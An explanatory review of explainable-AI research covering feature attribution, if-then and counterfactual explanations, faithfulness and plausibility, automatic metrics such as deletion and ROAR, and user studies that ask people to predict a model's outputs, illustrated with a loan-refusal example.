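# How people interpret explanations of AI behaviour, and the search for a computational theory of it

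## What is missing from explainable AI?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It exists because many of the systems that screen loan applications or read medical scans are opaque. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, derived each system's formula from past cases, and the formula may be far too large for anyone to read. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) calls a system a black box if observers either cannot see its internals or can see them but cannot understand them.

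In explainable AI, an explanation is anything shown to a person to convey why an AI system gave an output or how it will behave. Researchers have invented dozens of ways to produce explanations but know much less about what people conclude from them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) argued in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that the field had no proper theory of how people interpret explanations.

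### One refusal, four explanations

In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old with no job and no car applies to a bank for a loan of 10,000, and the bank's model rejects the application. We add that she has been a customer of the bank for three years. Why did the model reject her application?

One way to explain a model's output is to rank the features, or separate items of input, by how much they mattered. For a photograph, the ranking is usually shown as a saliency map, or heat map, which highlights the parts of the picture that mattered most. If a model labels a photograph "tench" (a freshwater fish), a red patch on the map marks the region that led to that label. For a loan file, the ranking is shown as a bar chart of feature importance, with longer bars for the items that mattered more.

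Feature attribution adds a direction. Each feature gets a signed score for how far it pushed the output one way or the other. The best-known method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and its scores have to add up to the model's output:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the output for the input x, φ₀ is a base value (what one would expect the model to output before learning anything about the applicant), and each remaining φ is the share of one of the M features. Suppose the bank's model produces a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the bank turns down anyone above 0.5. With invented numbers, the refusal might look like this:

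| Item in the file | Feature importance | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | – | 0.40 |
| No job | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Loan of 10,000 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Age 22 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| No car | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Customer for three years | 0 | −0.10 |
| Refusal score | – | 0.90 |

The importance column follows *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which keeps the scores that support the output and sets the others to zero. The chart therefore doesn't show her three years as a customer, although they counted in her favour.

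A SHAP figure like +0.30 is the average change in the model's expected score when one of the applicant's details is revealed, taken over every order in which the details could be revealed one at a time. Five features have 120 possible orders. Learning that she has no job might raise the score by 0.26 if that detail comes first and by 0.34 if it comes last. The result also depends on the comparison group. If the bank had compared her only with other unemployed applicants, her lack of a job would have scored zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite an experiment in which Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

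An explanation can also be an if-then rule. The method of Guidotti and colleagues generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one, queries the black box about each of them, fits a small decision tree to the outputs and takes the rule from the real applicant's branch. Her rule is that if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and asks for more than 5,000, the black box refuses the loan. The method also produces counterfactual rules, which give changes that would reverse the decision. She would get a loan if she were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if she had a clerk's job and a car.

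*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that rules and counterfactuals differ in strength. A counterfactual requires only that some changed application would succeed, while a rule requires that every application meeting its conditions fails. The difference matters to customers because a bank might advise one of them to raise her income from 500 to 700 and close one of her four accounts, even though it has already approved someone else with an income of 500 and four accounts.

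Finally, the bank might give the file to a language model, which can make a decision and explain it in words. Such a self-explanation might read: "I would decline, because the applicant has no income from which to repay a loan of this size." In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned rows of data about income, heart disease or staff turnover into short written profiles, and asked 18 language models for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. The explanation may come before the answer, as reasoning, or after it, as a justification.

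Now suppose the applicant asks whether a job would have got her the loan. Someone who has seen only the importance chart may well say yes, because her lack of a job has the longest bar. Someone with the signed scores can subtract 0.30 from 0.90, get 0.60, and say no. This is an easy mistake to make, because the 0.30 compares her with an average applicant, and a clerk's job could have a negative score of its own. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, and that treating the scores as effects of a change requires further assumptions. The if-then rule doesn't settle the question, since with a job she would no longer meet its conditions, but many people would take it to mean that applicants with jobs succeed. The counterfactual rule pairs the job with a car. The sentence about income would probably lead most people to say yes.

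### Faithful, plausible and understood

The reader of an explanation is the person who is shown it. Papers often call this person the "explainee" or "user". A reader's mental model is their idea of which inputs lead the AI to which outputs. It may be detailed or vague, and it may be wrong.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the bank's language model would refuse our applicant whether or not she had a job, but would approve her if she were 30. Its remark about income would then be plausible but unfaithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that a convincing explanation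 counts as plausible even when the AI's output is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters by imagining a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences then follow from reasons that played no part in the prediction. They also separate faithfulness from usefulness, with a fictional system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, trust the system more when it is right, and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have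 nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

The problem is especially acute for self-explanations, because language models write fluently about anything. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful. It argues that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to how it arrived at that answer. Mayne and colleagues take a more favourable view. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Researchers rely on stand-in measures that make different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating those measures as an open problem.

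Faithfulness relates the explanation to the AI, and plausibility relates it to the reader. But the ultimate goal of explainable AI is a relation between the reader and the AI. Yang and colleagues put this most clearly. The AI maps inputs to outputs, the reader has a mental model of that mapping, and the reader understands the AI when the two agree. For example, we could list every file the bank might receive with the AI's decision beside each one, then make a second list with the decisions the reader would expect. A good explanation brings the second list closer to the first.

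This notion of understanding is deliberately narrow. A reader could correctly predict all of a model's decisions without knowing how it computes them, and somebody who has to repair the model would want to know more. Yang and colleagues concede that predicting an AI's output is a few steps removed from practical work such as auditing and debugging. But a great advantage of this notion is that researchers can measure it by asking people to predict what the AI will do.

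Faithfulness is not enough, because an explanation's usefulness depends on what its reader infers from it as well as on what it contains. Even if the attribution scores in the table were perfectly accurate, a reader could wrongly conclude that unemployment adds 0.30 to everybody's score. The scores are a local explanation, meaning that they describe only one applicant. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that users sometimes stretch local explanations into beliefs about the model as a whole.

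### What a theory would have to deliver

In 2022, Yang and colleagues wrote that there were "no computationally precise theories of how humans interpret AI generated explanations". Researchers had many technical measures of faithfulness, and they commonly assumed that shorter explanations are easier to interpret, which ignores what the reader already believes. To find out what people would actually conclude from an explanation, they had to run a user study, and then another for each new method or application. User studies are expensive, and new methods appear faster than anyone can test them. Without a theory, researchers couldn't tell how far the results of one study applied to another. For example, a bank that tested bar charts on its customers would learn little about how they interpret if-then rules, or even bar charts for mortgages.

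A computationally precise theory would calculate the probability that a person who sees the input x and the explanation e will conclude that the AI's output is c, which Yang and colleagues write as P(c | e, x). Suppose the bank shows people the applicant's file and the importance chart, conceals the decision, and asks them what the model decided. A precise theory takes the file and the chart and returns a probability for each answer, perhaps 0.80 for "refused" and 0.20 for "granted". If the bank then asks 200 people, about 160 of them should answer "refused". If only 110 do, the theory is wrong about this case. By contrast, the paragraph above on whether a job would have helped the applicant contained only guesses about what people "may well" say, which hardly any survey could have shown to be false.

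Yang and colleagues add that a theory must at least predict people's answers better than one could from what they would have guessed without an explanation. Most people shown the file of an unemployed 22-year-old who wants 10,000 might guess "refused" straight away. A theory that merely reproduced this guess would look accurate but contain nothing about explanations.

They also want a theory to represent the steps of human inference and draw on findings from cognitive science. A machine-learning system trained on thousands of readers' responses could output probabilities, but it would be a second black box, with the usual doubts about how it behaves on unfamiliar cases. This demand is reasonable, but it is separate from the demand that a theory be refutable. A trained predictor is just as open to refutation as a psychological theory, but when it fails, nobody learns why.

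### Hypotheses and diagrams

Psychologists had spent decades studying how people understand explanations. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) surveyed this work in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, written for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. They wrote that, strictly speaking, psychology had no comprehensive theories of explanation that make strong predictions, only "a roster of hypotheses".

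Many of these hypotheses have experimental support, although Mueller and colleagues caution that most of the studies used either college students with simplified problems or schoolchildren. The hypotheses are also hard to apply. One is that people prefer simple explanations that refer to a single cause, and another is that people tend to prefer complex explanations when they can see both kinds and compare them. Both may be true, but they don't settle whether the bank should send our applicant a one-line rule or a chart with five bars. They concern which explanation she would like, and don't specify how strong either preference is or what she would believe about the bank's model after reading each explanation.

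The review also reproduces several flow charts of how people explain things. One of them, by Krull and Anderson, starts when a person notices an event and proceeds through a series of yes-or-no branches. Mueller and colleagues observe that the hard part of explanation is in the boxes for formulating and resolving the problem, and that the chart does not specify what happens inside them. Studies of AI systems did not fill in these details either. Researchers agreed that users' mental models were crucial, but few of the evaluations in the review examined them directly.

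*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent framework, Cognitive Understanding of Explanations (CUE), and describes it as a formalized cognitive model. CUE divides understanding into perception, comprehension and interpretation, and pairs each stage with a property of the explanation: legibility (can the reader make out its parts?), readability (can the reader process them without undue effort?) and interpretability (can the reader draw conclusions about the AI?). The display, the reader's goals and the reader's prior knowledge all influence the process. CUE is a sensible checklist for designers, but it is not a computationally precise theory by the standard of Yang and colleagues, because it contains no equation that takes an explanation and returns the probability of a conclusion.

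The consequences are visible in CUE's own test. Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, 16 images each, with heat maps in three colour schemes. Participants judged whether the AI had classified each image correctly, then rated their confidence, effort and efficiency. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, and the colour scheme made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants with visual impairments reported less confidence and more effort than the others, and the gap in confidence was wider with a colour scheme designed for accessibility than with one of the ordinary schemes.

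Labarta and colleagues take these results to validate CUE because poor legibility led to strain at the later stages. That is hard to accept, because they measured the last stage, interpretation, by accuracy, and accuracy did not change. They respond that task outcomes were "decoupled" from the earlier difficulties. But if the model is supported whether accuracy falls or stays the same, then accuracy was never a test of it. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since everybody was close to chance. The results would have counted against a model that predicted a specific drop in advance, say five percentage points under the least legible colours.

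Partial theories that make quantitative predictions have appeared since 2022, starting with one that Yang and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their complaint, which covers only saliency maps. Two models of people working with small tables of data followed in 2026. The model in *CoAX* covers importance and attribution scores, and the one in *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is for comparing numerical weights with decision trees.

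## How is an explanation scored without asking people?

Researchers who propose a new way of explaining AI seldom test it on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many do. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. In 253 of these, the title or abstract contained a phrase suggesting that humans had taken part in an evaluation. They read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported a human study of some kind.

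The true share is almost certainly higher. To be among the 253, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" almost directly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The phrase "user study" did not count. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict an AI's decisions, but a search like this one would miss their paper because its title and abstract contain none of the required phrases. The 18,254 papers also include some that hardly need a user study, such as those that use explanations for scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times what they found, it would be only 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from top AI conferences, 1 in 5 of which evaluated explanations with users, so the true share may be higher than 7%.

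A keyword search also can't show how good the studies were. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable.

By either estimate, most papers rely on a few examples or on scores that a computer can calculate. The main scores measure faithfulness, stability, complexity and agreement with human annotators.

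### Faithfulness by removal

Most automatic measures of faithfulness start from the idea that if a feature drove an output, removing it should change the output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this idea into two scores for saliency maps, called deletion and insertion.

Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 of showing a tench. We divide the photograph into four equal parts, which contain an angler, the fish's head, its tail and some water. Suppose also that the model has seen so many tench in the arms of anglers that it relies mainly on the angler. Map A ranks the angler as most important, while map B ranks the head and tail above the angler. To calculate deletion, we black out the parts in each map's order and run the model again after every step:

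| Parts removed | Map A (angler, head, tail, water) | Map B (head, tail, angler, water) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. For map A, the averages of neighbouring probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Each covers a quarter of the picture, so the area is 1.05 × 0.25, or about 0.26. A low score is good because it means the probability dropped early. Map A is therefore the more faithful of the two, although map B looks more sensible. Insertion, by contrast, starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the most important parts first, so a high score is good.

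DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined a similar pair of scores for texts. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its answer after reading the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the bank's model gives our loan applicant a 0.90 probability of refusal, and the explanation highlights the words "has no job" in her profile. If removing those words lowers the probability to 0.50, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.40. If keeping only those words lowers it to 0.80, sufficiency is the drop of 0.10. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

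Nothing in these calculations refers to a reader. A map that nobody could make sense of can still get an excellent score.

The scores also depend on how one removes parts of the image. A model trained on ordinary photographs has never seen one with a patch blacked out, so the probability may change because of the black patch itself. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain background for a balloon, so they use a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they fill the gaps with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that researchers calculated such scores in inconsistent ways, and that these choices could significantly affect the results. The scores were also statistically unreliable for individual maps,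 so rankings of methods based on them might not be trustworthy.

Another problem arises when either of two features would have been enough. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone who lacks a job or lacks a car, and our applicant lacks both. If we remove her unemployment from the file, the model still refuses her because she has no car, so her unemployment looks irrelevant. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that whichever feature we remove first will seem useless.

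*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed retraining as a way to deal with the unfamiliar holes that removing pixels leaves in an image. Its procedure, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every image and trains a new model on the altered images. Because the new model was trained on images with holes, if its accuracy is lower than the original model's, the missing pixels must have contained useful information. ROAR takes a lot of computation, because the researchers train five models for each combination of explanation method and amount of removal.

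Retraining also produces a new model, which may have learned something different from the model being explained. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes a model that uses only one feature, x₁, when another feature, x₂, would have worked equally well. An explanation that names x₁ is correct. But if x₁ is removed, the retrained model learns to use x₂, accuracy stays the same, and the correct explanation fails the test. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that altering a map without consulting the model can often improve its ROAR score. They trace this to a bias in favour of blurry maps. Such an alteration can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't show that a map is more informative.

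### Stability and complexity

A stability score measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One makes many slightly altered copies of a photograph, produces a saliency map for each, and averages their differences from the original photograph's map. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) state the underlying assumption that people may struggle to understand a classifier if its explanations vary between nearly identical inputs.

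That is plausible, but a method can be stable without explaining anything about the model. One that highlighted the middle of every photograph would be perfectly stable. *xAI-CV* (2025) describes one safeguard, which is to replace the model's learned settings with random ones and produce the map again. If the map stays the same, it didn't depend on what the model had learned. Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. The bank's rule for our applicant applied to people aged 25 or younger, so a faithful explanation for somebody of 25 should differ from one for somebody of 26.

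Complexity scores reward short or concentrated explanations, on the assumption that shorter is clearer. For a heat map or bar chart, a common choice is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total importance. In the applicant's importance chart, unemployment had half of the total, the size of the loan a quarter, her age a sixth and her lack of a car a twelfth, which gives an entropy of 1.73. The entropy would be 0 if one feature had all the importance and 2 if the four features had equal shares.

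The usual score for a counterfactual is sparsity, the number of features it changes. Our applicant's two counterfactual rules each change two features, so they score the same, although one requires her to wait until she is over 25.

### Agreement with human annotators

Researchers can also compare an explanation with what people marked in the same image or text. In the pointing game, an annotator draws a box around the object in a photograph, and a saliency map scores a hit if its most intense point falls inside the box. For texts, researchers can divide the number of words that both the explanation and the annotator marked by the number that at least one of them marked. If the explanation marks six words, the annotator marks four, and three of those are the same, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. DeYoung and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a match.

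These scores measure plausibility. If the annotator's box surrounds the tench, map B counts as a hit and map A as a miss, the reverse of the deletion test's result. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A map that correctly highlights the road would score lower. Treating agreement as evidence of faithfulness assumes that the AI uses the same features as people. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists this practice as a logic trap, and *AttributionLab* (2023) describes it as open to confirmation bias, because people who see a map highlight the object readily conclude that the network uses the object.

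DeYoung and colleagues found cases where the two kinds of score disagree. They scored several explanation methods on one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One method used attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that control how much each word contributes to later calculations. Another, LIME, repeatedly altered the text and fitted a simple formula to the model's outputs. Attention agreed with the human annotators more than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28, with random scores at 0.26), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13).

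### Do the scores predict usefulness?

In 2022 Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this question directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people and, after screening, analysed responses from about 240 for each of three image classifiers. The first distinguished huskies from wolves by relying on the background of snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the researchers chose images so that half of its answers were wrong.

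Participants studied five images along with the classifier's outputs and saliency maps. They then predicted its output for seven new images, this time without maps, and went through the whole cycle twice more. Other participants saw no maps at all, or saw maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. Colin and colleagues defined usefulness as accuracy after training with maps divided by accuracy after training without them. (The simulatability gain, a related measure, subtracts instead.)

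Colin and colleagues compared six attribution methods. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Saliency, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM use gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels or in the network's internal values. For the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM was best, with a usefulness of 1.34. By the last round, its users predicted the classifier's output correctly 84% of the time, against 63% for people without maps. For the leaves, Saliency and SmoothGrad were best, both with a usefulness of 1.13. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in both cases, and Colin and colleagues call it the most useful overall. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

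Colin and colleagues conclude that no faithfulness metric predicted how useful the methods were, although the main text of their paper plots only deletion. Some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores, and the overall relation between deletion score and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. They suggest that saliency maps fail when people need to know which features the model used as well as where they were in the image. For example, a red patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. In support of this, they found that the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

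This is good evidence that a better deletion score doesn't guarantee a more useful map, but weaker evidence about faithfulness itself. There were only six methods, and, as Baer and colleagues object, their maps also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden any benefit of faithfulness. Deletion is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, for the reasons above.

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by building the explanations themselves. They drew wavy lines, each containing either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heat map showed where to look, and the researchers reduced its faithfulness by sliding it sideways. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class that a simulated AI would assign to 20 more lines, with the heat map still visible:

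| Overlap between heat map and true region | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness clearly mattered, since nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75% right. But the difference between the 70% and 55% groups was negligible, and it's unclear whether the 100% and 85% groups really differed. Even with perfectly faithful maps, 28 of 51 participants scored below 80%, and many of them were close to guessing. The task was also artificial. Because no group worked without a heat map, the experiment can't show whether the poor maps were useless or misleading. Still, it is the best evidence so far that faithfulness helps people, though small improvements in faithfulness may make no difference.

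Other recent results are mixed. Kares and colleagues gave 166 technology graduates maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a method whose maps mostly highlight edges. Participants looked at three photographs of one kind of object and estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind correctly. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic measures, but people given Grad-CAM maps made the most accurate estimates, with an average error of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME.

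Kares and colleagues then checked whether people did better on the objects whose maps had better scores. Better deletion scores predicted better estimates for two of the three methods, contrary to what Colin and colleagues' work would suggest. Greater overlap with human-drawn boxes did too. On several other measures, worse scores went with better estimates. For example, people's estimates were better when Grad-CAM and LIME maps were less stable. But the study used only 12 kinds of object, so a few unusual ones could have produced these patterns.

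The result for overlap also differs from an earlier one. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly, and found correlations of at most 0.22 between overlap scores and people's accuracy. The difference in tasks may explain this, because people can often check a label by looking at the photograph, and then the quality of the map hardly affects their accuracy.

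*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic scores for counterfactuals, including sparsity (how few changes are made), with 167 people's ratings of 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only one score correlated significantly with the ratings overall, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed case is to past cases of its new class than to those of other classes. Several scores, including sparsity, correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms, while the correlations were mostly positive for obesity and weak for heart disease. Combining the scores didn't reliably help. With at most 30 explanations per topic, the study could detect only strong correlations, and it measured whether people liked the explanations, not whether they understood the AI. Still, the results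 count against the idea that fewer changes always make a better explanation.

### The case for automatic scores

Petsiuk and colleagues argue that keeping humans out of the evaluation makes it cheaper and fairer to the classifier. The fairness argument is strong, because an explanation's faithfulness doesn't depend on who reads it, and people who perfectly understand an unfaithful explanation are misled. If the bank blamed our applicant's lack of a car when its model had considered only her job, a clearer chart would make her more certain of something false.

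A user study might not reveal the error. People could rate the chart highly, and could predict the model's decisions well if most applicants in the study had both a job and a car or had neither. Their mistake would show only with an applicant who had just one of the two. An automatic test can try thousands of such cases.

However, this is an argument for caring about faithfulness, and a deletion or ROAR score is only an estimate of it. The scores are more convincing as grounds for rejecting an explanation than for ranking the rest. Researchers can reject a map that stays the same when the model's settings are random without recruiting anybody. Testing the remaining maps with people need not be very expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of their study at about $50 for each method and task.

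## How is an explanation tested by asking people to predict the AI?

If understanding an AI means having a mental model that agrees with it, then a natural way to test an explanation is to give it to people and ask them what the AI will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the AI's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the AI's output and an explanation, and work out what would have to change for the AI to give a different output.

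Doshi-Velez and Kim regard both tests as substitutes for a harder experiment. The best way to find out whether an explanation helps doctors diagnose patients is to have doctors diagnose patients with it. But doctors are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers can give laypeople a prediction task instead.

### Two tests and a score

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan officers understand its model. In a forward test, an officer gets an applicant's file with an importance chart and predicts whether the model refused the loan. In a counterfactual test, the officer is told that the model refused the 22-year-old applicant and names a change that would have got her the loan. Many different changes might work, so the bank would have to run the model on each suggestion to check it.

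Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the counterfactual test easier to run by generating the changes automatically. Their participants predict the AI's output on an altered input, such as whether it would still refuse our applicant if she had a clerk's job. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation the same way.

The usual score is the simulatability gain:

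simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If the officers predict 62% of decisions correctly without the chart and 70% with it, the gain is 8 percentage points. A negative gain means the explanation misled them. The formula also works when a computer makes the predictions, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make these predictions without using the explanation.

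Hase and Bansal measure each participant's accuracy with and without explanations. In their forward test, participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the AI's outputs, then predict its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same examples with explanations and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants predict the AI's outputs for a set of altered inputs twice, and see explanations of the original outputs only the second time.

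Hase and Bansal go too far in attributing any improvement only to the explanations, because participants also see the examples and attempt the questions a second time. The second score could rise through practice or fall through boredom. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by having a separate group who never saw any maps.

### How a test can mislead

The explanation may give away the answer. An officer who sees the table of signed scores for our applicant only needs to add up six numbers to get the model's output. He could get full marks without learning anything about how the model would treat the next applicant. Heat maps give away less, so a test that ignores this problem would also make signed scores look better than heat maps. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same cases for explaining and for testing. Their own forward test uses different cases, but participants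 couldn't look back at the explained examples while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

A test also needs a baseline without explanations. If officers predict the AI with 80% accuracy with the chart and 79% without it, the chart has helped very little. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier simulation study had compared the same examples with and without explanations.

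Participants may also predict the right answer instead of the AI's answer. One of the models that Hase and Bansal used predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it is right about 83% of the time. Somebody who knew everyone's income could therefore predict about 83% of its outputs while ignoring the explanations. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, and told participants so. However, this makes the model seem much worse than it is. Participants could not rely on the right answer in this way with Baer and colleagues' wavy lines, because nobody has prior opinions about which wavy lines belong to class A.

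If participants can skip questions, narrow explanations look better than they are. Suppose an if-then rule covers 3 of 20 applicants. An officer who answers only those three may well get all of them right, while an officer who has a vaguer chart and attempts all 20 will probably get a smaller share right. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every question.

Finally, a test can be too easy. If officers already predict 95% of decisions without help, even a perfect explanation can't raise their accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Because of this limit, called a ceiling effect, gains on an easy test aren't comparable with gains on a hard one.

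### The first careful test

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted the income model, others predicted a model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and ten did a second session with new data and a new kind of explanation. The study compared five kinds:

- LIME lists a few features with weights.
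- Anchor gives an if-then rule that holds with high probability.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case.
- The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- The composite combines all four.

The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. Each prediction counts once under the type of data and once under the type of test.

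| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's on the income data and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test. Twenty comparisons would produce about one significant result on average even if no explanation had any effect. But the margins of error were mostly around 9 or 10 points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily have gone undetected. The study is therefore more useful for its design than for its ranking of the methods.

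In one example where explanations did not help, the model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. The output changed to negative. Anchor's rule was that sentences containing "bittersweet" are positive, so it did not apply to the altered sentence. Only 7 of 13 responses were right after people had seen explanations, and none of the methods raised accuracy above that of the first attempt. The altered sentence also ended in "vibrant with devoid events", which no reviewer would write. Hase and Bansal defend such inputs because the model will still produce an output for them, and people who understand the model should be able to predict it.

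### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

People who can predict what a model will do should be better at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some could see the model's formula and others could not. The model used either two features or eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

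In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although nearly everyone would have done better by copying the model's price.

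The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. Participants who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with all prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, however, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing its formula then made no significant difference to whether they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't, but the difference essentially disappeared when a red message warned them that the apartment was unusual.

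Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the strange layout. They also consider whether participants' guesses about the model influenced their final prices, since the guesses stayed on screen in the first two experiments. People without a formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed low, and seeing that guess may have lowered their final price. If so, misunderstanding the model helped them. This can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step.

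These results come from laypeople working with one very simple model. Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after seeing in the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. But a simulation test alone would have ranked the short formula first, so a bank that wants its officers to catch bad decisions needs to test that directly.

### Saliency maps

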